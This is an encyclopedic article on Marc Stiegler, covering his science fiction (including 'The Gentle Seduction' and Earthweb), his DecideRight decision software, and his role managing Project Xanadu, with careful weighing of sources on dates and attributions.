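# Marc Stiegler: science fiction writer and designer of secure software

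## Who is Marc Stiegler?

Marc Stiegler (born August 1, 1954) is an American science fiction writer and software developer. Science fiction readers know him mainly for "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 short story about an ordinary woman who lives through overwhelming technological change, and for *David's Sling*, a novel about information technology and war. Programmers are more likely to know him as the manager of Project Xanadu, an attempt to build a worldwide library of linked documents, or as the designer of experimental desktop systems that limit what a malicious program can do. (The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler is a different person, though search engines often return him instead.)

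### Career

Stiegler studied at Heidelberg College in Ohio and at Virginia Tech. He began publishing fiction and working in software at almost the same time. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Stiegler, Marc*, his first published story was "The Bully and the Crazy Boy", in the November 1980 issue of the American science fiction magazine *Analog*. *The Curse of Xanadu*, Gary Wolf's 1995 history of the Xanadu project for WIRED, says he had worked in the software industry for nine years before he joined the project in 1988, so he must have started around 1979.

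Stiegler published more stories, and his first novel, *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire*, came out in 1984. He and Joseph H. Delaney assembled it from their linked stories about a sentient program. The novella "Valentina" won *Analog*'s award and received a Hugo nomination, according to the bibliography in Author Wars' *Marc Stiegler*.

His next novel, *David's Sling*, almost certainly dates from January 1988, though SF Encyclopedia gives 1984 and some bibliographies give 1987. The Author Wars catalogue entry quotes the book's copyright page: "First Baen printing, January 1988". Glass (1989), reviewing the novel for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, also gives 1988, and Wolf calls it "just-published" when describing Stiegler's arrival at Xanadu that year. The 1984 date looks like a mistake, perhaps carried over from *Valentina*, which had the same publisher. The 1987 date is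 more understandable, since a paperback with January on its copyright page can reach shops in December.

By 1988 Stiegler had earned enough to take time off and was, in Wolf's words, "happily unemployed". He came to the Xanadu office because he wanted to meet Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the case for molecular nanotechnology. Autodesk, a large maker of computer-aided design software, was then buying 80 percent of Xanadu, along with AMIX, a company building an electronic market for information and advice. Stiegler became Xanadu's manager. He kept publishing, with "The Gentle Seduction" appearing in *Analog* in April 1989 and a collection of the same title in 1990.

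The decision-making program DecideRight followed in 1995 and the novel *Earthweb* a few years later. (SF Encyclopedia dates *Earthweb* to 1999 and other bibliographies to 1998. Nothing as good as a transcribed copyright page settles that one.)

In the late 1990s Stiegler turned to computer security, first at a company named Combex and then at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. His years at Combex are hard to date because his conference biographies omit the company. He had joined HP Labs by January 2005, when it issued a technical report of his. In 2010 QCon, a conference for software developers, introduced him as a research scientist at HP Labs and the main designer of CapDesk and Polaris, two desktop systems built to withstand attack. He held the same post when he spoke at RSA Conference, a large security conference, in 2012 and 2013. RSA Conference's *Marc Stiegler* credits him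 with twelve years' work on "secure cooperation", which would date its start to about 2000.

Stiegler's next novel after *Earthweb* came some eighteen years later, when LMBPN Publishing in Las Vegas released *A Harmony of Enemies* in 2017. It opened the BrainTrust series, in which foreign engineers expelled from Silicon Valley set up on a fleet of cruise liners off San Francisco. Four more BrainTrust novels followed by 2020. He then published a book in each of the years 2021, 2022 and 2023, a much faster pace than in the 1980s. FictionDB lists *CyberMage*, a story of magic and murder for hire written with Michael Anderle and published in March 2025, as his latest. Fantastic Fiction's *CyberMage* page places it third in the Quantum Sorcery series.

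### Hypertext, molecular nanotechnology and the singularity

Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow on a computer. Ted Nelson, the founder of Xanadu, coined the word in the early 1960s, as Autodesk noted when it made him a Distinguished Fellow. Doug Engelbart's group at SRI, a research institute in California, developed links without knowing of Nelson and had them working by the end of 1968, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Stiegler took over at Xanadu before the World Wide Web existed, and Nelson's design was more ambitious than the Web that followed. As Wolf describes it, a link could run to and from any part of any document, and anybody could add one, even to a document somebody else had written. A reader could go straight from a claim to a stranger's objection to it.

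Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of machines and materials by placing molecules precisely. Ordinary manufacturing cuts, melts and presses matter in bulk, and chemistry usually lets vast numbers of molecules collide until enough of them react. Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, building a product piece by piece to a design. If such machines could also build more machines like themselves, they could multiply quickly, and goods would cost little more than their raw materials and energy. One hoped-for medical use was repairing tissue directly with devices small enough to work inside the body. In "The Gentle Seduction", such devices come in a pill that mends a bad back.

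The singularity is the name that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave to the point past which technological change is too fast and too deep for people today to predict. Forecasters normally assume that people much like themselves will be making the decisions. Vinge argued that once minds greater than human exist, whether as machines or as enhanced people, they will design the next technologies, including still better minds, and people today can no more anticipate the results than an animal can anticipate human inventions. The word comes from physics and mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which the usual equations stop giving answers. Vinge's claim is about the limits of prediction, and the outcome could be good or bad.

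Stiegler connected hypertext with the singularity in a non-fiction article, "Hypermedia and the Singularity" (1989), where he argued that linked text would speed up the growth of knowledge. He wrote it shortly before taking charge of Xanadu.

### The programming textbook

*Programming Languages: Featuring the IBM PC and Compatibles* was a guide to help personal computer owners choose a programming language. Stiegler wrote it with a co-author listed as Bob Hanson in some bibliographies and Bob Hansen in others. Baen, the science fiction house that published Stiegler's novels, also published this book.

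Lockwood (1985) reviewed the book in *Programming languages*, an article in the magazine *Creative Computing*. The book covers thirteen languages, from Basic, Fortran and Cobol to Lisp, Forth and assembly language. For each, it gives the language's history, features, best uses and references, then ends with a listing of the same program, Racetrack, so that readers can compare the languages. Stiegler and his co-author judged the languages largely by how well they handle big programs, looking at modularization (how well a language lets a programmer divide the work into separate parts) and abstraction (how well it lets one part use another without depending on its inner details). Lockwood gave the book an A and could "think of no better title to recommend" to a programmer choosing a language.

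The spelling "Hansen" has slightly better support. The bookseller's listing for *Programming Languages* on AbeBooks uses it, and so does Lockwood, though Lockwood's review also misspells Stiegler as "Steigler" and is therefore weak evidence on spelling. The listing dates the book to 1984 rather than the usual 1985, and a review from August 1985 fits either year. Both conference biographies say that *Byte*, then a leading computer magazine, chose the book as one of twenty key books on the PC, and the RSA biography dates this to 1986. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably Stiegler's own account of the honor.

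### DecideRight

DecideRight was a Windows program for choosing among several options based on multiple criteria. Avantos Performance Systems of Emeryville, California, sold it at a list price of $149, and shops charged about $99. The conference biographies attribute the program to Stiegler, but the two reviewers at the time named only the company.

One of them was Shultz, in *Decision-making can be made easy*, a 1996 column for California lawyers. Shultz opens with the example of a lawyer who has to choose an expert witness based on credibility, personality, past testimony and fees, when no candidate is ahead on most of them. DecideRight led the user through five steps to build a table of options and criteria. Each criterion had a weight, and each option had a rating on each criterion. The program combined these into an overall score for each option, which the "summary" column could show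 as a number, a bar or a word from "excellent" to "poor". It then generated a report on which factors had mattered most to the result.

The other was Herrick (1997), in *A Survey of Software for Decision Analysis*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School that compared DecideRight with about nine rivals. Herrick writes that users set the weights by dragging a box for each criterion, placing more important criteria closer to the top left of the screen. Herrick's screenshot shows someone choosing a college, with boxes for criteria including the strength of the program, low cost and a "fun social environment".

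Herrick and Shultz disagree about whether a user could type in real figures. Herrick says the user had to make subjective comparisons instead, and lists this as a limitation because someone entering many of them might be inconsistent, scoring similar aircraft speeds eight out of ten at one moment and nine at the next. Shultz describes a table with actual figures, including prices in thousands of dollars on a scale from 100 to 200, with lower numbers counting as better. Shultz is probably right, because the column gives specific ranges and headings and came out months before Herrick's thesis, in which Herrick says the survey does not review its packages in depth.

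Neither of them gives the formula. Herrick says only that DecideRight used its own model, while competitors such as Logical Decisions used established methods. The usual way to rank options by weighted criteria is to multiply each rating by its criterion's weight and add the products. The University of South Carolina's *Example Decision Matrix* does this for three software packages. Two of them tie at 16 points when all four criteria count equally, but one leads the other 45 to 36 when cost counts most.

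The following example is an illustration of that general method and not DecideRight's own calculation. It borrows two criteria and their ranges from Shultz's table: price, and the number of similar systems a vendor has already installed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The vendors and their figures are invented. Dollars and installations cannot be added together, so the first step puts both on a common scale, where 0 is the worst end of the range and 1 the best:

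rescaled rating = (rating − worst) / (best − worst)

A price of 110 thousand dollars becomes (110 − 200) / (100 − 200) = 0.90, and four installations become (4 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.33. The score is the weighted average of the two. If price counts three times as much as experience, vendor A gets (3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.33) / 4 = 0.76.

| Vendor | Price, thousands of dollars (rescaled) | Installations (rescaled) | Score if price counts triple | Score if both count equally |
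|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 (0.90) | 4 (0.33) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| B | 140 (0.60) | 10 (1.00) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 130 (0.70) | 7 (0.67) | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Vendor A comes first under one set of weights and last under the other, though the facts about the vendors are the same. A beats B only if price counts more than about 2.2 times as much as experience. So two colleagues who disagree about the vendor can find out that they really disagree about that ratio, which is much easier to argue about. To help with this, DecideRight let each member of a group save a "scenario" with different weights and ratings, which the group could then compare. Shultz thought this might bring people to a consensus, "with a little luck".

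A weakness of the method is that a user who sets a range carelessly changes the weights without noticing. If the price scale ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 100 to 200, the three prices would rescale to nearly equal values (0.89, 0.86 and 0.87), and vendor B would win even if price counted triple.

DecideRight won an award from the Software Publishers Association in 1996, but sources differ on which one. The conference biographies call it "Best New Business Software". Other accounts, citing the association's list of winners, call it "Best Numeric or Data Software Program", a category of its CODiE awards. The second name has better support, because it sounds more like a formal category and a list of winners is better evidence than a speaker's biography. The program may also have won both, since the association gave prizes in many categories.

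## What does Stiegler's fiction say about intelligent machines and rapid change?

Characters in Stiegler's fiction usually solve their problems by building better tools, often for sharing information. SF Encyclopedia describes the short stories as promoting "technological solutions to neatly couched problems", which is as much criticism as praise. The problems become less neat over time. The early books are about an artificial mind and a war, while "The Gentle Seduction" is about whether an ordinary person could live through the singularity and remain herself.

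### *Valentina* and *David's Sling*

In *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* (1984), a computer program becomes a person. A comment on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the rationality forum LessWrong, ranks the program among the earliest sentient software in fiction and contrasts it with mainframe intelligences such as HAL and Colossus. That seems fair, although Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* had a sentient program in 1977.

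HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a machine in one place, so an astronaut can climb inside and disconnect it, but a program can move to another computer or run on two at once. If someone deletes one of two identical copies, it isn't obvious whether anybody has died. A program also needs to run on computers that belong to other people.

The machines in *David's Sling* (1988) are weapons, and the main character is not an artificial person. The United States and the Soviet Union come close to war, partly because information does not reach the people who need it. A private institute devoted to clear thinking tries to build a cheap defense from commercial parts, and has to fight the American military bureaucracy to do it. As Glass explains in his review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, the weapons are unmanned and run on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected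 from human specialists. They attack the enemy's leaders and communications and mostly leave the tanks alone. An army that depends on orders from the top can lose the use of a thousand tanks when it loses one headquarters, so a cheap weapon that finds the headquarters is worth far more than it costs. In a 2010 MetaFilter discussion titled *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her*, after a line in "The Gentle Seduction", one reader remembered the Soviet Army losing badly to "robot hovercraft with miniguns".

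The institute also holds "decision duels", in which opponents argue a question in public under set rules so that listeners can work out what is true. Glass traces the idea to Eric Drexler and to Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who wanted a "science court" for technical disputes. The duels and the weapons both rest on the belief that the side with better information and reasoning can beat the side with more military hardware.

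Glass liked the book but found the institute's members cult-like at times. He also objected to their term "superrational", which they use for risking your life for the long-term good of your society. (Douglas Hofstadter uses the same word for something else in game theory.) Glass thought plain rationality was enough, since a person who values something highly can have good reason to risk death for it. He seems right about people who already care that much about their society. Calling the risk "superrational" pressures everyone else to take it without giving them a new reason to.

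The novel was a finalist for the Prometheus Award, a prize for libertarian science fiction. Stanley Schmidt, the editor of *Analog*, thought all politicians should have to read it.

### "The Gentle Seduction"

"The Gentle Seduction" (1989) is the story readers still argue about. Its heroine is 25 and works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier. In the opening lines, which JumpCrisscross excerpts in *The Gentle Seduction*, she is seeing Jack, who is almost 33 and works with computers. She can't think why he is interested in her, because he is so smart and she is "so ... normal". She doesn't want to be immortal, and the singularity is supposed to be at least a hundred years away.

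She comes to accept new technologies by using them. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists the main steps as headbands, nanobots (the tiny machines in the pill for her bad back), rejuvenation and immortality. Each one worries her at first, but once she uses it, the story repeats the refrain that it "just didn't seem to matter". By the later part of the story she has traveled far from Earth and can communicate with aliens.

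She never has to choose between her old life and the final one, which the woman by the mountain would have refused outright. She decides only about the next step, and each time she has already taken all the steps before it. So she can accept every stage of a change that she would have rejected as a whole, without being inconsistent.

Whether this should reassure anyone depends on whether the younger or the older woman's judgment counts. The older woman has tried the technology, while the younger one was only guessing, and people often dread a change but are glad of it afterwards. But some of these technologies may alter the mind that does the judging. A pill that mends her back doesn't change her values, so her being pleased with the result is good evidence that the pill was worth taking. A device that changed her thinking could make her pleased with it even if it did her no good.

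This is why the heroine's sense of self matters so much at the end. By then she can do many things at once, and a mind like that could split into separate streams of thought with nothing in common. If hers did, the woman who feared immortality would be gone and something else would be living on, so she would not really have become immortal. Stiegler's answer is the singing in the line that gave the MetaFilter discussion its title, which runs underneath everything she does and binds her mind together. The singing is an image of continuity more than an argument for it, and it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that a tune could hold a person together. But it does show that Stiegler thought her body, abilities and opinions could all change as long as something kept them hers.

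### Praise and objections

The story was nominated for the Locus Poll Award and *Analog*'s award, according to Author Wars' *The Gentle Seduction*. The 1995 anthology *Nanodreams* reprinted it alongside an essay by Drexler. In 2010, twenty-one years after it first appeared, the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's presented it in *Marc Stiegler's Gentle Seduction*.

A University of York reviewer of *Nanodreams* called it a "wonderful (over-)optimistic vision of the future" and admired its "brave stab" at showing life beyond the singularity. The reviewer took the point to be that people who aren't technology enthusiasts need a gentler introduction to it. The publisher went further in the front matter of Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990), promising that technology will ease us from "mere denizens of planet Earth to Masters of the Universe".

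Readers have disagreed much more sharply about the story. In a 2010 discussion on MetaFilter, one called it among the best stories they had ever read, and several others answered "*retch*". Users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, discussed it again in early 2026, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One had kept the story bookmarked for years as "my vision for the future". Another called it "technology propaganda" because a skeptical heroine learns to accept the wonders of technology as it changes her life.

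Some of the dislike is about Jack. A MetaFilter reader noticed that he keeps correcting the heroine by telling her what she actually feels, and another suspected Stiegler of thinking that people with different priorities just need re-education. Jack's opinions are not necessarily Stiegler's, but the plot proves Jack right, so that distinction doesn't answer the complaint. The best reply is that the heroine resists each technology until she has tried it herself, rather than changing her mind because Jack tells her to.

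A Hacker News reader made a more serious objection by asking for the story's "shadow image", in which people slide just as gradually into serfdom and escapism. The reader is right that gradual change can also lead to bad outcomes. A person who can accept immortality one stage at a time can accept constant surveillance the same way, and "it just didn't seem to matter" would fit that story equally well. "The Gentle Seduction" shows how people could come to accept enormous changes, but their acceptance doesn't show that the changes are good. In the heroine's case, the main evidence that they are good is that she keeps her health and her sense of self.

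A LessWrong commenter who was fond of the story eventually noticed that Stiegler had "simplified his problem" by writing about a relatively isolated person, which may be the most useful criticism of it. An isolated woman can wait until she is ready, but one with an employer, competitors and a family may find that everyone around her has already taken the pill and that she will lose her job if she refuses it. Her choice is then much less free, even if the pill is gentle. An enhancement can also give each user an edge over the others while leaving the whole group no better off, and a story about one person's choices can't easily show this.

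Other readers doubted that events would go this way. One on MetaFilter pointed out that real innovation is slow, hard work with frequent dead ends. Another saw religious themes in the story, with a perfect world beyond the border of death and a gentle guide aged about 33. A skeptic on Hacker News couldn't see why machines would keep biological life around once they were more efficient. This skeptic assumed that the machines and the people are rivals, but Stiegler's heroine takes the machines into her own body and becomes one of the greater minds herself. The story shows one way the rivalry might never arise, though it gives no reason to expect that outcome over others.

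### "Hypermedia and the Singularity"

The 1990 collection also includes "Hypermedia and the Singularity", a 1989 essay in which Stiegler argued in his own voice that hypertext would speed up the growth of knowledge. This is plausible because researchers spend a good deal of time looking for earlier work and finding out what others think is wrong with it. Linking objections to the claims they address would save some of that time, and fewer people would build on mistakes that somebody had already caught.

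If knowledge grows faster, dangerous technologies could arrive sooner as well as useful ones. The Xanadu developers had thought about this, and in *The Open Society and Its Media* (1994), a talk by Mark S. Miller and others in which Stiegler presented an example, they hoped to help people cope with new technologies "so that we may live to enjoy their benefits". To do that, hypertext has to speed up criticism more than it speeds up invention. The links to objections are therefore the important part, and a system that only made documents easier to find might not help much with safety.

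### *Earthweb*

Stiegler's *Earthweb* (first printed in May 1999) is about that kind of collective criticism, done very fast and for money. Every five years a huge robot-crewed warship called a Shiva arrives to wipe out humanity. Fleets have failed to stop the Shivas, so small teams of commandos called Angels must get inside and destroy each one. The fifth ship is in the Solar System, and billions of people watch the assault through the Angels' cameras.

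The watchers help by betting. They post forecasts, or "'casts", on sites called castpoints, and others bet for or against them. Writing a forecast takes work, because the wording has to make clear what would count as being right.

Chapter eleven, which Baen Books published online as *A Crack in the Wall*, follows one idea through this system. A boy named Peter listens to a recording of the Angels over and over and hears that a wall has a crack in it. His mother, Selpha, posts this as a forecast. The woman who words the forecast expects nobody will ever check it. But Paolo, who specializes in predicting the ships' layout, realizes that the crack could mark a corridor that the ship's repair machines have sealed. He posts that as his own forecast, bets on Peter's crack and offers a prize for any other cracks that prove real.

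Jessica, who is shadowing the commander of the assault, then extends the idea. The Angels need the Gate to the control room but can't find it where it was on earlier ships. She suggests that it may still be there, behind a sealed wall, and posts this as a forecast. The odds swing wildly, then settle at around 35 percent.

The novel uses odds, but the bet is easier to follow as a contract that pays $1 if the Gate is sealed in its usual place and nothing if it isn't. At 35 percent, the contract costs $0.35. A bettor who thinks the true chance is only 20 percent can take the other side for $0.65 and collect $1 if the Gate is somewhere else. By her own estimate, she wins $0.35 eight times in ten and loses $0.65 twice in ten, an average profit of $0.15.

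| Bettor's own estimate | What the bettor does | Result if the Gate is there | Result if it isn't | Expected profit, by the bettor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Buys the contract for $0.35 | +$0.65 | −$0.35 | +$0.25 |
| 35% | Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Bets against it for $0.65 | −$0.65 | +$0.35 | +$0.15 |

Anyone who disagrees with the price therefore has a reason to bet, and the bet moves the price toward that person's estimate. The price settles when the money on the two sides balances. People who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet next time, so the price should gradually come to reflect the better forecasters' estimates.

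New evidence also moves the price. Earth Defense pays Selpha to have Peter listen to recordings from the place where the Gate should be. The battle there was so noisy that Peter's analysis is nearly useless, and Selpha can report only that she has no evidence of a crack. Meanwhile, Paolo's team finds other oddities in the ship that suggest the Gate has moved.

The chapter gives only the final figure, but invented numbers show how the evidence could add up to it. In this example, the odds of a crack start out even. If Peter would hear nothing 80 percent of the time with a crack there, and always hear nothing without one, his silence lowers the odds to 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent. If Paolo's oddities are one and a half times as likely when the Gate has moved, the odds drop again to about 0.53 to 1, or 35 percent. Neither piece of evidence is strong, but together they lower the probability from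 50 percent to 35 percent.

Selpha makes her money here from selling analysis. More than a dozen clients hire her to answer the same question, and she sells almost seventy more copies of her report in half an hour. She is paid whether or not she is right. Selling analysis this way addresses a real weakness of betting markets, where careful research on a small question may cost more than anyone can win by betting on it. The original crack is a harder case, because if nobody goes back to check the wall, the bets on it never pay out and the market does little to reward accuracy. The forecast is still valuable, because it gives Paolo an idea.

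The chapter's best argument for letting everyone take part comes from Paolo, who is annoyed that he didn't think of the sealed Gate first. He reflects that with a couple of billion people involved, even someone a thousand times better than average will usually not be the first to have an idea.

The idea of betting on disputed facts came partly from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1999) wrote in a mailing-list post, *BOOK: EarthWeb*, that the novel drew on his "Idea Futures" and that Stiegler was an acquaintance. In *Idea Futures*, Hanson complains that pundits do well by telling good stories and supporting one another, whether or not they are right. He wants betting markets on most controversial questions, with the odds treated as the best available expert consensus. The general who oversees Jessica treats the odds in much the same way. When they go against her idea, he tells her that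 the crowd has probably made a better assessment, "just not the one we'd hoped for".

In *Earthweb*, another review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Hibbert (1999) thought the book's real strength was its picture of people with very different expertise solving problems together during a battle. Hibbert also liked a petty criminal who finds that planning heists has given him a skill he can sell honestly. The LessWrong commenter on GreaterWrong called the book "not-particularly-deep futurism" that mainly presents the idea of prediction markets. That summary is about right, but the chapter on the crack explains in more detail than the remark suggests how such a market might work and where it might fail.

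Most of the intelligent machines in *Earthweb* are humanity's enemies. Many of the forecasters believe each Shiva learns from what happened to the last one, and the sealed corridor is evidence for this. The humans have software to help them, but they fight back by connecting billions of ordinary people and paying them for correct forecasts, rather than by building a greater mind of their own.

### The BrainTrust and later books

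Stiegler returned to novels in 2017, still interested in what clever people can do if nobody stops them. The BrainTrust books are about engineers living at sea, beyond the reach of the government that expelled them. The books earned him more Prometheus Award nominations. Their premise concerns immigration and regulation more than artificial minds. *CyberMage* (2025) moves even further from his early work, into magic.

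## What did Stiegler do at Xanadu and AMIX?

Stiegler managed the Xanadu project from 1988 to 1992, while Autodesk was paying for it, and it released no product in that time. When Autodesk gave up on both Xanadu and AMIX, he briefly helped AMIX and then left. He founded neither Xanadu, which was Ted Nelson's idea, nor AMIX, which was the economist Phil Salin's.

### From Nelson's lecture to Drexler's circle

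Stiegler first heard Nelson speak at a CD-ROM conference that Microsoft sponsored. Wolf reports in *The Curse of Xanadu* that the flyer was crude, the lecture was manic, and Stiegler's first impulse was to laugh. Then he decided that if Nelson could really do it, "he's going to change the world". He waited by the stage entrance to ask whether Nelson had a team and how he was funding it. Nelson said they were paying for it themselves. Stiegler thanked him and walked away because he didn't believe "three guys in their spare time" could build such a thing.

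When Stiegler visited the Xanadu office in 1988, hoping to meet Eric Drexler, Autodesk was already investing heavily in Xanadu. Salin, who had helped negotiate the deal, told him the project was the chance of a lifetime. The programmers were less keen on having a manager. By Stiegler's account, they had planned to find someone with a good résumé and keep him in a closet until Autodesk sent a visitor.

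Drexler's circle had been following Xanadu closely. Drexler was president of the Foresight Institute, a group that wanted to prepare society for nanotechnology. In *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), Chris Peterson wrote that the institute had considered paying for a hypertext publishing system itself, as a last resort, because companies seemed uninterested. John Walker, Autodesk's founder, had told Peterson that Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* helped convince the company to go ahead with Xanadu. The same issue thanks Gayle Pergamit, who handled Xanadu's inquiries from software developers, for helping Foresight look for an executive director. It also welcomes Arthur Kantrowitz, whose science court was the basis for the duels in *David's Sling*, to Foresight's board of advisors.

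Peterson's article doesn't mention Stiegler, though, so it is much stronger evidence of the project's link to Foresight than of his. The evidence for his link is Wolf's remark that Stiegler wanted to meet Drexler, and a talk Stiegler gave with Mark Miller, one of Xanadu's lead designers, in which they thanked Drexler for connecting hypertext with the evolution of knowledge. Neither shows how well Stiegler and Drexler knew each other.

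Miller's motives are clearer. In the talk, he says he rejoined Xanadu in 1988 largely because he was afraid of nanotechnology, as well as excited by it. He didn't think any individual was clever enough to solve the problems it would bring. Better public discussion was the only hope he could see at the time, although he later saw others.

### What Xanadu could do that the Web does not

Xanadu's links ran both ways, so a reader could see the links that other authors had made to a page. Readers can't see these on the Web, where links run only one way.

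Xanadu also handled quotation differently from the Web, where somebody who quotes a paragraph normally copies it, and the copy has no connection to the original. In Xanadu the quoting document contained only a pointer, and the system fetched the original text whenever a reader opened the page. Nelson called this transclusion. All the text was stored in one shared pool, and a document was an ordered list of pieces from it.

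Suppose a textbook says there is a fourth law of thermodynamics (Miller's example of a mistake), and call that sentence piece 2. The piece numbers and documents here are invented:

| Document | Pieces, in order |
|---|---|
| Textbook, first edition | 1, 2, 3 |
| Magazine article quoting the textbook | 7, 2, 8 |
| Textbook, second edition | 1, 2, 4 |

A physicist who reads the magazine attaches a note to piece 2 saying there is no such law. The note belongs to the piece, not the magazine, so readers of either textbook edition can see it too, even though the first edition is older than the note. The same lists make it easy to keep old versions. The two editions share pieces 1 and 2, so the system can show a reader that only the last piece has changed.

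Nelson also wanted to use transclusion to pay authors. If every quotation points to its source, the system can charge a small fee for each reading and pass it on to the author. But Stiegler's team was not building that business. A contract called the Silver Agreement reserved royalty-based publishing for Nelson and left Autodesk to sell the software for other purposes. (Wolf dates the agreement to 1988, but the short history on Project Xanadu's website (1999) says 1983.) The plan in 1988 was to start with a product for individuals and groups of fewer than ten people.

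Nelson never accepted the Web as a substitute. Stevens (2023), in *Code and Critique*, quotes him as calling it "precisely what we were trying to PREVENT".

### Criticism that travels with the claim

"The Open Society and Its Media" explains why the team thought these features mattered so much. Miller and Stiegler gave it as a talk, sharing credit with their colleagues Dean Tribble and Ravi Pandya, and the journal *Extropy* printed it in 1994. Miller begins with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge evolves much as living things do. People propose ideas, the ideas spread, and criticism weeds out the bad ones. But criticism can't weed out a bad idea if the idea spreads without it.

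Miller thought that paper and one-way links both cause this problem, and that honest students can make it worse. In a field with two rival schools, a student in one might read an attack on the other, follow the reference, and arrive at the weakest part of the other school's work. The more references the student checks, the sillier the rivals look. With two-way links, the student could also start from a favorite paper from their own school and find the best attacks on it.

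A reader could even learn something from a missing reply. In conversation, people notice when somebody has no answer to a good objection, but in print it's hard to tell whether an answer exists somewhere else. If all the replies are linked to the objection itself, a missing reply is obvious, and it means more because so many people had the chance to write one.

This is a good argument, but transclusion keeps objections attached only to exact quotations. Someone who rewords the false claim creates a new piece with no objections attached, and rumors mostly spread in new words. Popular documents also attract junk links. Miller asks his audience to imagine how many links would point to the First Amendment. His remedy was to let people endorse the links worth reading, so that readers could choose to see only those endorsed by people they trusted. That would help with junk, but if students trusted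 only their own school's endorsers, the schools would still be divided.

Stiegler's contribution was a story, which he and Tribble acted out with the Xanadu software. It is set in 1997, then still in the future. A company named WidgetPerfect is designing a new widget when its rival Microwidget brings out one with a better part. Dan, in marketing, links a new requirement to the relevant line of the technical plan. He means to phone Ruth, the engineer, but a large order distracts him. Ruth finds the requirement anyway, because she has set a "detector" on her plan that alerts her when anybody attaches one, and she changes the part. She means to phone John about the cost, but smoke starts pouring from the laboratory. John has a detector for changes to the plan, and he corrects the budget. The three make these changes without completing a phone call, and the company saves thousands of jobs.

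The story is funny and makes the software easy to understand. But its three colleagues all want the same widget to succeed, which makes it a much easier case than Miller's. Ruth wants to hear about the problem with her plan, while people in a public dispute often don't want to know what is wrong with their side, and the software can't make them read the objections it shows them.

### Starting again

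When Walker announced the Xanadu purchase on April 6, 1988, Autodesk promised a product within 18 months, or by about October 1989. Roger Gregory, who had kept the project alive through its poorest years, already had a lot of code for the server, the central machine that would store the documents. The team sent an early version to some outside users, who found it was broken.

Gregory wanted to fix the old program, but Miller thought its problems went deeper. According to Wolf, it handled transclusion clumsily, couldn't keep track of versions, ran slowly, and had no security features. Miller also worried that after 25 years of promises, a weak first release would ruin Xanadu's reputation. He and Stiegler took charge, and the team threw away Gregory's code. That also meant abandoning the 18-month schedule, although nobody seems to have said so openly.

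The designers then chose to write prototypes in Smalltalk, which lets a programmer get a rough version working in days, and to have others translate them into C++ for the finished product. The plan was reasonable as long as the prototypes eventually stopped changing, but they didn't. Michael McClary, who did much of the translating, once sat through a long lecture by Miller on Xanadu's final shape. By the time he had thought it over and returned with questions, Miller and the others had redesigned every part he wanted to ask about.

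These were mainly Miller's technical decisions, but Stiegler backed them and dealt with the people who objected, including Johan Strandberg, whom he fired. He explained his view of Gregory to Wolf with a parable about an expedition to the North Pole. A volunteer who walks east but drifts a little to the north is a hero, because he'll get there in the end. In a company that pays salaries and will eventually run out of money, the same person is "somebody you have to fire". Gregory kept his job, partly because he owned a share of the company and got on well with Walker. The parable is a fair account of why volunteers and businesses need different managers. But it also applies to Miller's designers, who were paid to build a universal library and kept stopping to work on other problems that interested them.

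### Whose fault was it?

Gregory told Wolf that "Stiegler and Miller screwed up the entire thing" and insisted that his own version had been within six months of shipping. Project Xanadu's short history partly supports him, since it says the older design takes its number, 88.1, from "its time of near-completion and shelving". But the version that outsiders tried did not work.

Miller said much the same about the version that replaced it. He believed the team had solved the hardest design problems by the end of 1991 and needed only six more months when Autodesk withdrew in 1992. According to the talk, the server worked, though it had some bugs and was slow in places, and the user interface was at a preliminary stage. Rob Jellinghaus, who tried to write a better interface after Autodesk left, agreed that the features existed, "provided you were a rocket scientist". He needed about 20 lines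 of difficult C++ just to get a piece of text out of the server. So Miller was probably right that most of the hard inventing was over, but too optimistic about how long it would take to make the software usable in an office. No finished product appeared later in the 1990s either, but the team had little money by then, so that doesn't prove him wrong.

Walker blamed the team's way of working, writing that it had "hyper-warped into the techno-hubris zone" by trying to design, in one go, a system for "quadrillions of individuals over billions of years". He thought programmers should get a product to market quickly and let it "compete, adapt, or die", as Wolf puts it. He complained that when a grand design fails, people always find some excuse, and he listed "a bad manager" first, which is a partial defense of Stiegler.

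Walker's explanation fits the evidence best. When Jonathan Shapiro arrived to write the documentation, he asked the designers to describe a typical customer and got vague answers. A team that doesn't know its customer can't tell which features to leave out, so it has no good reason to stop designing. Identifying the customer and limiting the design are more a manager's job than a programmer's, so Stiegler bears a real share of the blame. Nelson blamed him too, along with Miller and Shapiro. Nelson said that whenever he asked about progress, somebody told him it would take six months.

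Most of this history comes from Wolf, and several people objected to his article. Nelson called it "definitely" libelous in a radio interview quoted on OSNews. Wardrip-Fruin (2004), in *Wired and the vision thing*, complained that it showed Nelson in the worst possible light just when many readers were hearing of him for the first time. Jonathan Vos Post, an early Xanadu programmer, wrote a letter to the magazine, which he published in full as *Full Reply to Wired Xanadu Article* (Post, 1998). He calls the article "an excellent first try!" but finds its heroes and villains too neat. He lists Stiegler (as "Steigler") among the people he didn't regret spending time with.

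Wolf also overstated at least one point when he wrote that Tim Berners-Lee created the Web "completely ignorant of the Xanadu propaganda". Berners-Lee had certainly heard of Xanadu early on. A note with his initials on *Ted Nelson and Xanadu*, an early page from CERN, the laboratory where he worked, says that he owned a copy of Nelson's book *Literary Machines*. The copy was the 1990 edition, so he may have bought it after he first proposed the Web in 1989.

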